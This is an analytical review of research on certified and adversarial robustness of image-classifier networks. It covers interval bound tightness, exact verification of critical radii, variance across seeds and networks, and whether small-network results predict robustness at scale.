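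Perfect tightness is very restrictive. In a network with two linear layers and no ReLUs, it requires all paths from a given input to a given output to push that output in the same direction. With ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, the direction of the effect can be set freely for only 19 of the 100 input-output pairs.

For a four-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, Mao, Müller and colleagues estimated tightness for very small changes around each image:

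| Training | Accuracy | Tightness | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | Not given |
| IBP-R (a weak IBP penalty) | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |

Networks with tighter intervals were less accurate, and among the three certified networks, the tighter ones also had lower proved accuracy. The CTBench networks show the same pattern at small radii, where the best ones have a tightness close to zero. At larger radii the relation is unclear. So a network does not need tight intervals to be robust, or even to be provably robust if the verifier is complete.

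Interval bounds also work better on some architectures. Before training, their tightness falls roughly with the square root of a network's width but exponentially with its depth. Mao, Müller and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10, and the share of training images that IBP could prove robust peaked at seven layers. Widening the network continued to help up to 16 times the usual width, with diminishing gains. On test images, wider networks had higher proved accuracy in all but one comparison. The peak at seven layers is probably why networks of that depth are standard in certified training, which makes the networks with exact results shallower than many ordinary image classifiers. De Palma and colleagues report that plain IBP training does not work directly in a common setup with an 18-layer residual network, partly because the bounds explode at the start.

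The problem also appears in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) shows that the intervals can widen with each step even when the network shrinks differences between inputs.

Finally, certified networks tend to fail on the same images. For each of 10,000 test images, Mao, Balauca and Vechev counted how many of six certified networks a verifier could prove robust. They compared these counts with the counts expected if the networks failed independently.

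| Setting | Proved for none of the six | Expected | Proved for all six | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

The overlap also holds across architectures. On MNIST at 0.3, 526 images were unproved for both a five-layer and a seven-layer IBP network, against 48 expected. The six certified networks therefore provide much less evidence than six independent samples would. The researchers propose that each image has an intrinsic difficulty. That may be right, since some of the same images are hard for almost any two classifiers. But the comparison includes no adversarially or ordinarily trained networks, so it can't show whether the difficulty lies in the images or comes from the training.

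Certified networks also respond differently to changes they weren't trained to resist. In tests of accuracy on MNIST images with 15 kinds of corruption, certified training helped more than adversarial training when only the outlines of the digits remained, while adversarial training did better on images with an added stripe. Both did worse than ordinary training when the brightness changed.

### Why attacks can look nearly exact

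PGD can end up in the wrong place if the slope of the loss changes direction. Suppose the toy network has unequal slopes:

m(x) = 1 − 1.5·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

With ε = 0.8, x = 0.8 is an adversarial example, because the margin there is −0.2. But an attack that starts slightly to the left of 0 moves further left and stops at −0.8, where the margin is 0.2, so it misses the adversarial example. This failure is possible because both units are unstable. If every unit is stable, the margin over each rival class is linear, and one step down its slope to the edge of the allowed region finds its minimum.

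Certified networks have few unstable units and should contain few such traps. In the CIFAR-10 comparison of six training methods, the gap between attacked and proved accuracy ranges from 0.11 to 3.28 points and is generally larger for networks with more unstable units. The gap is an upper limit on how far the attacks overstate robustness, so the IBP network's attacked accuracy is almost exact. But unstable units also cause timeouts, which widen the gap even if the attacks miss no counterexamples. The attacked accuracy of these networks also takes into account counterexamples that the complete verifier found, so PGD alone may be less accurate than the table suggests.

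An experiment that changed the training loss gives better evidence. Some researchers save time by training on a single-step attack, but the network can learn to resist that attack while remaining defenceless against attacks with several steps. De Palma and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network this way on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under a multi-step attack fell to nearly zero about halfway through training at radius 8/255, and by the third epoch (pass through the training data) at 24/255. Adding an IBP term with a suitable weight prevented the collapse at both radii. Penalising wide intervals therefore made a weak attack more informative.

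This creates a selection problem in measuring how accurate attacks are. Having few unstable units helps both the verifier finish and the attack find the worst case. Researchers can measure an attack's error only where the verifier finishes, so they tend to measure it on networks where attacks work well. The 0.11-point gap on the IBP network is therefore weak evidence that attacks are equally accurate on an ordinary network.

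Adversarial training also makes networks smoother. It greatly reduces the number of unstable units, and De Palma and colleagues found that the IBP loss of adversarially trained networks fell as the training attack took more steps. With five or ten steps, the loss also fell as the training radius grew. They attribute this to multi-step attacks making networks more nearly linear around each image. The finding is compatible with the very low tightness of PGD networks, because narrower intervals can reduce the loss while the ratio of true to computed width stays the same.

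Attacks may therefore be fairly accurate on adversarially trained networks too, as the attack was on average in Carlini and colleagues' small MNIST experiment. But the attack's error on the PGD network in CTBench at 2/255 could be a fraction of a percentage point or many points, because the verifier proved robustness for none of the ten images it tried.

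## Do exact findings agree among the networks that can be measured?

If a finding varies among small networks, it is a poor basis for claims about large ones. Most exact studies cover a few networks at one or two radii, which is too little to show how much findings vary. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test by estimating the critical ε of up to 100 images on each of many networks and comparing the results.

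### Searching for the critical ε

For MNIST, the researchers considered 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Each query runs a complete verifier on one image at one of these radii.

Tjeng and colleagues suggested halving the range after each answer, but this can waste an hour if a query times out. Bosman and colleagues instead split the range into three parts by running two queries at once, and cancelled either query if the other's answer made it redundant. On their first set of networks, this raised the average computing time per image from 2.8 to 3.5 hours but cut the average wait from 2.7 to 1.9 hours.

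The search records an image's critical ε as the largest radius at which the verifier proves the image robust, even if queries at larger radii time out. For example, if the verifier proves robustness at 0.003 and finds an adversarial example at 0.005, the search records 0.003. The recorded value is a lower bound, and the smallest radius with a known adversarial example is an upper bound. The paper calls the difference the verification gap.

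The first set consisted of 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training and roughly 100 to 3,000 hidden units, all widely used in verification research. The researchers started with 15 but left out three that caused errors, such as running out of memory. For each network, they kept the images it classified correctly from the same 100 training images and 100 test images, which gave 2,301 cases in total. Timeouts and errors widened the gap in only 61 of them, so the results for these networks are close to exact.

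### How similar were the twelve networks?

The average critical ε on test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068, so the most robust network was about two and a half times as robust as the least. But the distribution of critical ε had a similar shape across networks. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the distribution is log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the values form a bell curve and the values themselves have a long tail of unusually robust images. The researchers also found no significant difference between training and test images for any network. They conclude that a modest number of images may be enough to describe a network's robustness.

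The evidence for both findings is modest. Both rely on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the share of measured images whose critical ε lies below each radius with the share that the fitted distribution predicts. The test rejects the fit if the largest difference between these shares is too big. At the usual 5% significance level, the threshold for n images is about 1.36/√n, which is 13.6 percentage points for 100 images. A fit to 100 images could therefore predict that 5% of them lie below some radius when 15% do, and still pass the test. An error of that size matters because the least robust images are usually the ones that a safety case depends on.

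This threshold also applies only if the curve was chosen in advance. A curve fitted to the same images will lie closer to them, so a fair threshold would be about 9 points.

For five of the networks, the researchers measured another 400 training images, and the log-normal fit failed the test. They say the test becomes too strict for large samples of rounded values. But for a network with an average critical ε near 0.07, rounding in steps of 0.002 widens the gap between the curves by at most about 3 percentage points, and the threshold for 400 images is 6.8 points. A simpler explanation is that the log-normal distribution is only a fair approximation, and 400 images are enough to show this.

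The comparison of training and test images was even less sensitive. With 100 images in each group, the two curves could differ by 19 points without the difference being significant. The average critical ε was higher on training images for ten of the networks, by up to about 12%, and equal for the other two. Every network was tested on the same images, so these twelve results are not independent, and the 100 test images may have been a little harder. Still, a small real difference is possible.

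Follow-up work by the same group supports using the log-normal distribution as an approximation. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues measured 1,000 images on three of the same networks. They estimated the radius at which 95% of correctly classified images are still robust, with and without assuming a log-normal distribution, and the two estimates were compatible. The assumption reduced the number of images needed to tell which of two networks was more robust from about 200 to about 100. Because the networks and most of the method are the same, this is not an independent replication, and the researchers call for tests on more networks.

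### Which network is the most robust?

Exact measurements at different radii can rank the same two networks in opposite orders. At ε = 0.012, a network with two hidden layers of 512 units was robust on all of the training images it classified correctly, while a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units was robust on 93% of those it classified correctly. At ε = 0.04, the figures were 49% for the first network and 66% for the second.

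Summarising each network with one number doesn't remove the problem. The table compares the average critical ε on test images with the ranking that Kielhöfer and colleagues obtained from the 95% radius.

| Hidden layers | Average critical ε | Rank by average | Rank by 95% radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 1,024 units | 0.068 | 1 | Tied for 1 |
| 4 of 256 units | 0.067 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 of 512 units | 0.038 | 3 | Tied for 1 |

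The network with four hidden layers has almost twice the average critical ε of the one with two, but a larger share of its images are very fragile. Either ranking could be right for some purpose, so an exact result that one network is more robust than another should be reported with the radius or summary measure used.

Which images were fragile also depended on the network. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by critical ε on each network and calculated the rank correlation for each of the 66 pairs of networks. A correlation of 1 means that two networks put the images in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The correlations averaged 0.55 on training images (range 0.18 to 0.82) and 0.39 on test images (range 0.13 to 0.72).

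A correlation of 0.39 is fairly weak. If the values are roughly bell-shaped after rescaling, two networks with this correlation agree on which of two random images is more robust about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.82, they agree about 81% of the time. Fragility therefore depends partly on the image and partly on the network, even among networks that all had ordinary training on the same data. Agreement among ordinary networks seems weaker than the overlap between certified networks' failures, although the two studies measured agreement in different ways.

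The correlation was lower on test images than on training images for 61 of the 66 pairs. The researchers suggest that training makes networks similarly robust on the same training images, but that this similarity only partly carries over to new ones. They also noticed that networks with similar architectures tended to agree more. But architecture cannot fully explain agreement, because two networks with the same number of layers and parameters had a correlation of only 0.34 on test images. One classified 99.5% of test images correctly and the other 75.7%, so they must have been trained very differently.

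### Ten copies of one network

Even networks with the same architecture and training recipe can give very different results. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a small residual network on MNIST and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They stopped each run when accuracy reached 99.4%. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

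| Radius | Average proved share | Standard deviation across the ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.057 points. When the researchers split the 100 images into two halves, the copies that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966, so the differences between copies were not due to chance in which images were used either.

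However, these shares count only images proved robust, so part of the variation may come from how easily the verifier finishes. The share fell from 81.6% to 22.3%, but if critical ε were spread around its average about as widely as in Bosman and colleagues' fully connected networks, the share of robust images would fall only to about 60% between these radii. Bosman and colleagues also measured two convolutional MNIST networks with ordinary training, whose average critical ε was at least 0.127, far above 0.008. Timeouts therefore probably caused much of the fall, and perhaps much of the variation between seeds.

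If so, selection bias can arise even among copies of one network. A researcher who keeps the copy with the highest proved accuracy may be choosing the one that is easiest to verify. Le and Cao also advise against picking the best seed, but their reason is that its advantage may not last. On a second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation between the two halves fell as low as 0.311. But that figure comes from ten networks and 50 images per half, so the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to strong.

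Le and Cao also list 11 papers on robust training that report gains of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. All of these gains are smaller than the largest variation Le and Cao found on either task. The comparison is loose because their networks had ordinary training, and they chose radii at which the proved share was changing fast, where differences between copies are largest. Networks trained for robustness may vary much less.

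### Other training methods and datasets

Bosman and colleagues next retrained two of the fully connected MNIST networks on adversarial examples, using PGD and a simpler, single-step attack called FGSM. None of the four resulting networks passed the log-normal test on test images. Two convolutional networks with ordinary training also failed, so the pattern can break without adversarial training. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, one network failed with ordinary training but passed after training with either attack. Bosman and colleagues found no consistent pattern across the datasets, so the log-normal shape is a finding about one narrow class of networks. Another group had earlier reported that critical ε, estimated with an incomplete verifier, looked normally distributed for some networks.

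The benefit of adversarial training was more consistent across networks. PGD training raised the average critical ε on training images from 0.030 to 0.270 on one MNIST network, from 0.073 to 0.290 on the other, and from 0.009 to 0.027 on a traffic-sign network with about 1,000 hidden units. These increases agree in direction with Carlini and colleagues' result on a much smaller network, but they range from threefold to ninefold. On a larger traffic-sign network, the recorded average doubled, but the verification gaps were so wide that the bounds alone cannot rule out a slight fall.

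These averages leave out misclassified images, and adversarial training changes which images a network misclassifies. PGD training lowered the second MNIST network's test accuracy from 94% to 78%. Counting every misclassified training image as having a critical ε of zero would reduce the gain on that network from 4-fold to about 3.6-fold. The correction would be larger for a less accurate network.

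### How selection returned

The method mostly failed on CIFAR-10. The researchers tested a fully connected network with about 6,000 hidden units on 100 randomly drawn test images. For many of the images the network classified correctly, the verifier could not resolve a query at any radius.

| Training | Correctly classified images | Wholly unsolved | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57 | 17 (30%) | 40 |
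| FGSM | 35 | 18 (51%) | 17 |
| PGD | 47 | 29 (62%) | 18 |

The researchers could easily have added images until each version had 100 solved ones. They chose not to, because selecting images for their verifiability "could introduce bias towards easily verifiable images". This was the right decision, because the share of unsolved images was twice as high after PGD training as after ordinary training. Adding images in this way would have made the samples larger without making them more comparable.

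They then dropped this network from further analysis, citing its low accuracy and the unsolved images. They also dropped two convolutional designs for CIFAR-10 that had similar problems, and the convolutional traffic-sign networks. This avoided a biased figure for CIFAR-10, but it meant that the selection was now among datasets instead of images. Although the study covers many kinds of network, its firm conclusions are nearly all about MNIST, the same easy dataset that most other studies use.

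*Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks* (Wünsch, 2026), a thesis supervised by two of the same researchers, reports robustness distributions for much deeper residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Wünsch searched for the smallest radius at which a PGD attack succeeds. This gives only an upper bound on each critical ε, so it cannot show whether the exact findings hold for those networks.

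Selection also affected the MNIST results through the training method. The table shows the two convolutional designs. Each range starts at the average critical ε recorded on test images and ends at that average plus the average verification gap. The hours and timeouts cover training and test images together.

| Network | Training | Average critical ε | GPU hours | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
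| Smaller | Ordinary | 0.138–0.150 | 537 | 484 |
| Smaller | DiffAI | 0.149–0.155 | 160 | 156 |
| Smaller | PGD | 0.159–0.196 | 1,957 | 1,884 |
| Larger | Ordinary | 0.127–0.143 | 722 | 656 |
| Larger | PGD, radius 0.1 | 0.133–0.186 | 2,063 | 2,004 |
| Larger | PGD, radius 0.3 | 0.288–0.324 | 1,619 | 1,537 |

The paper groups DiffAI with adversarial training, but DiffAI is a form of certified training because it trains on computed bounds. It made the smaller network quicker to verify than ordinary training did and halved the average gap from 0.012 to 0.006, while PGD training tripled the gap to 0.037. The PGD network was still more robust than the DiffAI network, since its lowest possible average is slightly above the DiffAI network's highest. A researcher who kept only networks with narrow gaps would therefore drop the more robust of the two.

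Comparing only the recorded values would also be misleading. On the larger network, PGD training at radius 0.1 appears to have raised the average critical ε by only 5%, from 0.127 to 0.133, but the ranges are consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of nearly 50%. Recorded values are lower bounds, and they are further below the true values on networks that are hard to verify, so they tend to understate the benefit of adversarial training. The researchers suggest that the low quality of these measurements may partly explain why they saw little improvement.

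### Why did adversarial training make verification easier in one study and harder in another?

In the 2017 experiment, Reluplex finished more than twice as many searches on the adversarially trained network as on the standard one. When Carlini and colleagues instead measured the size of a change by adding up the changes to all pixels, Reluplex finished 64 searches on the adversarially trained network and 6 on the standard one. Bosman and colleagues found the opposite on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 units, where PGD training raised timeouts from 3 to 178 and total running time from 171 to 758 hours. On their larger fully connected MNIST network, timeouts rose from 40 to 227, although total running time hardly changed.

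A larger radius may explain why some searches became harder. PGD training raised the average critical ε ninefold on the network with 256-unit layers, and a search for the critical ε has to settle queries close to that value. A larger radius makes more units unstable, and *FocusBranch* likewise proved a smaller share of cases when more pixels could change. But in the 2017 experiment, the searches became easier even though the distances grew about fourfold. Something must have outweighed the larger radius there, and neither study tested what it was.

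Three explanations are plausible, but all are conjecture:

- **Network size.** The 2017 network had 72 hidden units, so no radius could make more than 72 of them unstable. The networks in the later study had 512 and about 3,000, which leaves much more room for the number to grow.
- **The solver.** Reluplex works directly on a system of linear equations, so it may benefit more from the sparse layers that Xiao and colleagues saw after adversarial training. Later verifiers rely more on computed bounds, and wide input ranges make those bounds looser.
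- **Where the search starts.** Carlini and colleagues started each search from an adversarial example found by an attack, so even the first queries were fairly close to the smallest successful change. The later study searched the same range, up to 0.399, for every MNIST network. On a network with a critical ε near 0.03, most early queries are far above it, where adversarial examples are easy to find. On a PGD-trained network, the same queries may fall close to the critical ε, where verification is hardest.

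The starting point can explain only part of the difference. After PGD training, the share of test images with an unanswered query between the largest proved radius and the smallest known adversarial example rose from 5% to 35% on the network with 256-unit layers. Those queries are close to the critical ε on any network, so verification near the critical ε did become harder.

The effect also depends on whether robustness is checked at a fixed radius or measured by searching for the critical ε. In Ferrari and colleagues' comparison at a fixed radius, fewer images were left unsettled for the network with stronger adversarial training. A more robust network can be easier to verify at a small fixed radius because its critical ε is further from that radius. A search for the critical ε removes this advantage because it tests each network near its own critical ε.

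An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by running an old and a new solver on the same pairs of networks, at several sizes, with each radius set to a fixed fraction of the image's critical ε. Without such a test, knowing that a network was adversarially trained is not enough to predict whether its results will be missing.

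## Should a result from a small network hold for a large one?

Carlini and colleagues gave the strongest argument that a result from a small network should hold for a large one. Their proofs covered networks with only 72 hidden units, but adversarial training, the defence they tested, can be used on much larger ones. *Double Visual Defense* (2025), for example, applies it to an image model trained on the web-scale dataset DataComp-1B. Carlini and colleagues reason that a defence that fails on a large problem probably also fails on a small one, where a verifier can expose the failure. If the verifier instead proves that the defence works on the small problem, they argue, engineers can use it on large ones "with increased confidence".

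### What follows from the premise

Let L mean that a defence works on a large problem and S that it works on a small one. The premise is that if L is false, S is probably false. The contrapositive, that if S is true, L is true, would follow if the premise didn't include "probably", but it can fail because the premise does.

Suppose that one in ten proposed defences works on large problems, and that 90% of those that work and 20% of those that don't pass a test on a small network. A defence that fails on large problems will then probably fail the small test too, with a chance of 80%. But out of 100 defences, 9 that work on large problems and 18 that don't will pass the small test, so only a third of those that pass work on large problems.

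Passing the small test still raises the chance that a defence works at scale from 10% to 33%. If half of all defences worked at scale, passing would raise the chance from 50% to 82%. The claim of increased confidence therefore holds as long as defences that work at scale pass the small test more often than those that don't. For a new defence, 10% is the more realistic starting figure, since attackers had already broken more than half of the defences in papers accepted at a leading conference in 2018. A higher starting figure is reasonable for adversarial training, which had held up better than most.

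Carlini and colleagues claim no more than this. They say that their proof does not guarantee that the defence works at larger scale.

A defence that fails on a small network may still work on a large one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, using convolutional networks trained on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The smallest network had two filters in the first layer, four in the second and a hidden layer of 64 units, and the experiment repeatedly doubled this size. Small networks could learn the digits with ordinary training, but adversarial training with PGD made them assign every image to the same class. Larger networks learned to resist the attack. Verifying only the small networks would have correctly shown that adversarial training failed on them, but not that the method doesn't work.

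A "small problem" can mean a small network or an easy dataset of small images. Most networks with exact results are small and trained on such datasets, so the premise has to hold when either the network or the dataset changes.

### Do larger networks resist attacks better?

Mądry and colleagues also compared two residual networks on CIFAR-10, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. The attack used 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 8/255.

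| Training | Network | Accuracy | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Narrow | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| FGSM (one-step attack) | Narrow | 87.4% | 0.0% |
| FGSM (one-step attack) | Wide | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Narrow | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Widening a network tenfold gives most of its layers about a hundred times as many weights. With PGD training, the extra width raised accuracy on unaltered images by 7.9 points but accuracy under attack by only 2.1. The researchers concluded that robust classification needs more capacity than ordinary classification, because the boundary between classes has to avoid a whole box around each image. In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) replicated parts of this work and agreed that capacity helps, but argued that it may not be enough for full robustness.

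Later studies trained many more networks, but their accuracies, like the figures above, come from attacks and are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. For *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, with 36 to 266 million parameters. They varied the training loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and gave some networks a million extra synthetic images. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and the best reached 60.14% accuracy. Among the best networks at each level of training compute, accuracy grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.01. At that rate, a hundred times as much compute raises an accuracy of 50% to about 52%.

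Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used far more data. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. One of their formulas for the test loss, which combines performance with and without an attack, is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. Training compute is roughly proportional to N·D, so on a fixed budget a larger network sees fewer images. The best use of extra compute, according to the fit, is to increase N and D at about the same rate.

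This predicted that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute on more images, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder. With more compute, a larger network trained on 500 million images reached 73.71%.

Lack of data may therefore explain much of why Debenedetti and colleagues found that extra compute improved robustness so little. Network size mattered more in their results when training included the synthetic images. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern for width alone. They varied the width of CIFAR-10 networks by a factor of 16 without adding data. Accuracy under attack on the training images kept rising with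 width. On test images it levelled off at the middle width, though adding training images continued to help.

The effect of depth is harder to isolate because both scaling studies analyse only the total number of parameters. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites separate vision studies in which greater depth and greater width each improved robustness.

Two recent papers on much larger models report different effects of size, but they used different kinds of tests. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the attack success rate falls by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, averaged over random changes, geometric masks, and collections of corrupted or restyled pictures. None of these tests involves a search for the worst allowed change, which is what a verifier checks. *Dithering Defense* (2026) used deliberate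 attacks on three sizes of the image model DINOv2, with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters, and concluded that larger capacity alone gives no protection.

Using more compute when a model runs may also make it more robust. For models that process both images and text, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that, at a radius of 16/255, the extra compute helped models that were less robust, even those with no adversarial training.

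In language models, the benefit of size also depends on training. An attacker on a text classifier searches for tokens (words or fragments of words) that change its output. These changes are discrete and need not be slight, so the radius has no direct equivalent. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained classifiers of several sizes until a strong attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. On a spam-detection task, the number of adversarial examples needed fell as N^−0.42, where N is model size, so a model ten times as large needed about 38% as many. Because each example takes more compute to process on a larger model, the total compute for the defence still rose about fourfold. When the models were trained against a weaker attack instead, none reached the target at any size.

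### Why is MNIST unusually easy to defend?

Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and a network can exploit this to erase an attacker's changes. Consider the function

g(x) = ReLU(x − 0.35) − ReLU(x − 0.65).

The function g returns 0 for pixel values up to 0.35 and 0.3 for values from 0.65 upwards. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can lighten a black pixel to 0.3 or darken a white one to 0.7, but g's output stays the same. If every original pixel were exactly black or white and the network first applied g to each one, no allowed change could affect its prediction.

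The trick fails for grey pixels. At the same radius, an attacker can move a pixel of value 0.5 anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, which takes g through its whole range. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, about 0.03, the attacker can still change g for any pixel with a value between roughly 0.32 and 0.68, and colour photographs contain many such pixels.

Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST networks learned to use thresholds during PGD training. Only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer were active. Each had a single non-zero weight, so it multiplied each pixel by a constant, subtracted another constant and applied a ReLU. Two networks with different random starting weights both learned such thresholds. But thresholds alone did not make a network robust. When the researchers built the features they had seen in the robust networks into another network by hand, without adversarial training,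 PGD attacks succeeded on every test image.

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) uses these filters to dispute the claim that capacity improves robustness, because the networks left most of their capacity unused. The objection is somewhat convincing for MNIST, but it doesn't explain why the CIFAR-10 networks kept improving as parameters and data increased together.

Ding and colleagues tested the effect of pixel values by altering the images and retraining the networks. They pushed CIFAR-10 pixels towards 0 or 1 in steps. At saturation level 16, a value of 0.6 becomes about 0.91, but the pictures remain recognisable, and networks with ordinary training classify them almost as well as the originals. The researchers also compared Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, with a version that shows only the outlines. All the networks below had PGD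 training.

| Images | Accuracy | Attacked | Lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 85.4% | 43.2% | 42.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 80.0% | 79.7% | 0.3 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.2% | 65.3% | 15.9 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, outlines only | 87.2% | 86.6% | 0.6 points |

Blurring MNIST digits had the opposite effect and made networks less robust. Provable robustness also varied with the images. When Ding and colleagues rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 and used certified training, they could prove that at most 3.00% of test images were misclassified or vulnerable. On the original digits, the same method could only prove that at most 37.70% were. Part of that difference may come from looser bounds on the original images.

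The researchers could not fully explain the effect. Saturated images leave an attacker less room to change pixels, which must stay between 0 and 1, but removing those limits did not produce the expected drop in robustness. Saturation also increases the distance between images of different classes. Yet when the researchers rescaled black-and-white MNIST images to match the distance between classes in blurred ones, 98.6% of predictions on the rescaled images survived attack, compared with 91.3% on the blurred ones.

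Thresholding is a counterexample to Carlini and colleagues' premise, because it works on MNIST and fails on photographs. Much of the strength of an exact result for a convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3 may therefore come from the dataset. Carlini and colleagues' own network could not have thresholded each pixel separately, because its first layer has only 24 units for 784 pixels. Its gain from adversarial training must therefore have come from something else.

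Thresholds may also contribute to robustness beyond MNIST. *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (2022) found many thresholding filters in the first layers of robust image classifiers. Even on MNIST, high accuracy at one radius is a limited result. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argue in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that the dataset is far from solved, because the changes that fool existing networks are either small or meaningless to a person.

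### Do larger images make attacks easier?

MNIST images have 784 inputs and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, but a standard ImageNet image has 150,528. Larger images may be more vulnerable because small changes to many inputs can add up.

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures by whether their average brightness is above 0.5, and each of 3,072 inputs is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of the average is 1/√(12 × 3,072), or about 0.005. At a radius of 8/255, an attacker can shift the average by about 0.03, which is six standard deviations, and so change the classification of almost every picture. If the classifier used only one input, the attacker could change the classification only when that input was within 0.03 of 0.5, or about 6% of the time. Ding and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. Vulnerability therefore depends on how a classifier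 combines its inputs as well as on how many there are.

In a newly initialised network, each of the d inputs typically has an influence proportional to 1/√d, so small changes to all d inputs that push the output in the same direction have a total effect proportional to √d. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that vulnerability grows this way for common architectures before training. Its experiments suggest that PGD training can remove the dependence on image size.

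According to other theorems, any classifier with enough inputs must have an adversarial example for nearly every image. These theorems assume that the images of each class are spread fairly evenly over the space of possible pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this assumption by estimating the volume of a box around all the images of a class. The volume shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose, and with their estimates the best-known of these theorems gives no useful bound. Robust classifiers may therefore exist for real images of any size, though this does not show that training can find them.

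The same team then trained 192 networks on three datasets, each at four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. The pictures showed the same things at every resolution, so only the number of inputs changed. For each network, the researchers measured the smallest mean squared change per pixel that let an attack succeed on 90% of the correctly classified images. This threshold generally fell as resolution rose, including for networks with adversarial training. That conflicts with the more hopeful result for PGD training.

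The apparent size of the effect depends on the measure. On pictures of vegetable seeds, the required mean squared change for one residual network with a denoising step fell from 0.0000711 at the lowest resolution to 0.0000176 at the highest. The typical change per pixel is the square root of this, so it halved, from about 2/255 to 1/255. But the highest resolution has 39 times as many pixels as the lowest, so the total distance between the original and the altered image tripled. Exact studies usually limit the largest change to any pixel, which this experiment did not measure. Its results suggest that a critical ε from small images is too optimistic for large ones, but they don't establish by how much.

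The relation may also not hold for very small images. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) resized MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers. Robustness generally fell as images grew, but it was also poor at the smallest sizes under most of the attacks tested.

### How robust will the large network be?

A small network's exact robust accuracy is a poor predictor of a larger network's robust accuracy on another dataset. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy at a radius of 0.3, but their wide CIFAR-10 network kept only 45.8% at about a tenth of that radius. Larger networks and more data increase robustness, while natural images and higher resolution reduce it, and no formula combines these effects.

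The measure also changes meaning for very robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under attack and showed them to three people and GPT-4, who judged 727 to be invalid, meaning that the altered picture no longer clearly showed the object in its label. Some clearly showed something else. The team estimated average human accuracy at about 90%, assuming that people would also correctly classify the images the network got right. All three people were members of the team, so the estimate is rough, but it means that a perfect score at 8/255 may be neither possible nor desirable. This limit matters little for less robust networks, because their scores are well below it.

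Their formula also levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, around a billion times as many as they used for their best network, so this forecast is a very long extrapolation.

### Will the better training method still be better?

Comparisons hold up better across network sizes when the difference is large. PGD training beat ordinary training by 42.9 points on Mądry and colleagues' narrow CIFAR-10 network and by 42.3 points on the wide one. Training on the one-step attack failed completely on both. Carlini and colleagues also found, using exact measurements, that adversarial training helps, though the fourfold gain in distance they measured may not carry over to a larger network.

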